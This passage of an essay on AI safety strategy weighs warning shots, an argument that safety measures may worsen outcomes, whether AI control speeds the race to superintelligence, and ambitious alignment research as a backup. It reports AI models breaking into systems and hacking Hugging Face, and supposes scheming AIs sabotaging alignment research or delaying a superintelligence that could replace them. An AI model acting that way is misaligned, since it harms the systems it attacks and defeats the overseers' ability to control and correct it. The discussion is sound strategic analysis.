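The response was still weak by the standard of the calculation above. None of these official measures has slowed the development of more capable AI, and Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay in pretraining. A worse incident later might produce a much stronger reaction, but it would also be more dangerous.

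The break-ins support Greenblatt's view that people need to look for incidents. Anthropic found its cases only by searching old records, so less monitoring would have meant fewer warnings.

Developers can therefore prevent the harm and keep much of the warning's value if they have to disclose the attempts their safeguards stop. Aviation does this too by collecting reports of near misses as well as investigating crashes. A failed attempt will probably frighten politicians less than a disaster would, so disclosure only partly answers Kulveit. But it would at least stop companies from responding to every incident by saying only that the system worked.

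### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further than Kulveit and argue that safety measures in general may make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. Nobody should give it to her, because it will help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she may then die instead of breaking a few bones.

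Their argument about AI has four premises.

1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome for the world.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

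Most readers will probably object to the first premise. The three philosophers defend it by arguing that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision while destruction does not. They also argue that even if AI helps improve the defences, the danger will sometimes happen to be ahead of them. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they are far from showing that failures are certain.

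Giving up certainty does not refute the argument, though. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one 10 million. If the early failure would prevent the later one, safety measures that avoid the early failure are worthwhile only if they leave less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of the later one.

The second premise is weaker because it assumes that an early failure would make later ones less likely or less harmful. A climber who breaks her leg stops climbing, but AI companies kept developing new models after the 2026 break-ins. If they would also continue after a disaster that killed 10,000 people, allowing that disaster would add 10,000 deaths without reducing the larger danger.

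Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and someone can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but it is obviously still right. They reply that an attack on the village might lead the town to protect itself. That is possible, but Kulveit makes the same claim about warning shots, and it needs evidence about how people react.

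In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues consider the view that only a very bad failure would end dangerous AI development for good, and that an early failure would be too mild. They call this view somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it. If it is true, a milder first failure could be worse in the long run, which makes the claim look even less secure.

The argument applies to some fallbacks much more than others. Control resembles the chalk, because it lets a developer use more powerful AI than it could otherwise risk. A capability limit or a slowdown is like keeping the climber close to the ground, so the third premise does not hold. If ambitious alignment succeeded, it would make the first premise false, because safety would stay ahead of danger as AI improved. Someone who accepts the argument has reason to favour restraint until a scalable method is found, which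 is roughly MIRI's position.

### Safer AI and a faster race

Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that seemingly safe AI will attract more funding, which will bring dangerous AI sooner. Control could have this effect even if the public never heard of it, by making misaligned models more useful. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly in alignment tests. If safeguards had made that model acceptable to release, the company would have had less reason to shelve it.

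Investors seem to need less reassurance than this theory suggests. Basu notes that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in the same week, after its models had hacked Hugging Face. Investors were still putting large sums into AI when its dangers were unusually visible, so better control would probably not have made much difference to funding.

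The effect on research could be larger. A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that if a technique gets good work out of AI, people will use it to speed up superintelligence research at least as much as alignment research. If both go ten times as fast, alignment researchers are no closer to finishing first.

Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, though he did not claim that this made the objection wrong. He thinks letting developers get more use from AI for a given amount of risk is generally a good bet.

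Another commenter argued that using control to stop a scheming AI from sabotaging research speeds up superintelligence research only if the AI would have sabotaged that too. A scheming AI might find alignment research easier to sabotage, because capabilities research has clearer tests of success. Control would then help alignment research more than capabilities research. But the AI might also want to delay a superintelligence that could replace it. Nobody in the discussion had a convincing estimate of which motive would be stronger.

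Some acceleration of dangerous AI may be acceptable if control lowers the risk enough. If alignment research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a control measure that also removes a tenth is worth having unless it brings dangerous AI forward by more than a year. If research halves the remaining risk each year, the same measure does more harm than good beyond about eight weeks of acceleration. Control is most likely to backfire when alignment research is going well and only needs more time.

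A slowdown would remove most of this problem. One critic wanted supporters of control to say more clearly that their strategy also requires a pause on superintelligence. Greenblatt's plans include slowdowns where they are politically feasible, but a company can adopt control without the rest of his plans.

### Ambitious research as the backup

In 2017, Christiano presented less ambitious work as something to turn to if his three requirements proved infeasible. By 2026, he described ARC's ambitious research as the backup in case existing methods break down. If they do, he writes, the existing work gives researchers time to develop another approach. On this view, control and ambitious research each depend on the other, because control cannot last and a new method may be useless if it arrives after a takeover.

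Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding of how AI systems behave, and that he underrated such work in 2016. He thinks only a small effort should go to fundamentally new methods, the kind of work ARC does. But he believes the safety community undervalues that work, and he expects ARC to reduce the risk of takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Among 8 billion people, that difference amounts to 32 million lives on average. This is his estimate of his own project, but even a tenth of that benefit would justify a small research group.

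Ambitious research also increasingly relies on AI. ARC's researchers use it extensively, and ARC wants to automate its own work as quickly as possible. A scheming AI could sabotage this research as easily as any other, so ARC has reason to want good control. Ambitious research could also improve control. Even partial success at explaining neural networks might help developers estimate how often a model will do something dangerous, which they need to know to control it.

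Carlsmith makes a similar case for combining technical research with slowdowns. He supports significant effort to restrain AI development, but disagrees with advocates who want the safety community to give up on technical progress and promote restraint almost exclusively. He thinks serious work on making AI safe is worthwhile even if alignment turns out to be difficult, especially work on making AI alignment researchers safe. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which would lose a lot from a long halt, though he writes in a personal capacity.)

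Work on ambitious alignment can also crowd out work on fallbacks. In 2022, *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* complained that MIRI seemed almost certain alignment would fail but had not properly discussed the alternatives. It asked how low the chance of success would have to be before other approaches deserved attention, and its suggestions included international cooperation on narrow AI services. Some readers replied that MIRI had considered a ban on AI research and thought it hopeless, since the world had not even managed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

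Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that campaigners try that easier ban first. The essay's objection was that there might not be time to do one after the other. That possibility is also the best reason to start on fallbacks now. If governments don't develop ways to verify a treaty until alignment has clearly failed, they may need a slowdown years before they can enforce one.

Some of these efforts will still conflict. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the best strategy may be to help safety research advance faster than capabilities if alignment is easy, but to create a global system for shutting AI research down if it is very hard. Someone who works on control inside an AI company needs that company's trust and access to its best models, while someone campaigning for a halt may need to persuade the public that the same company should not be building those models.
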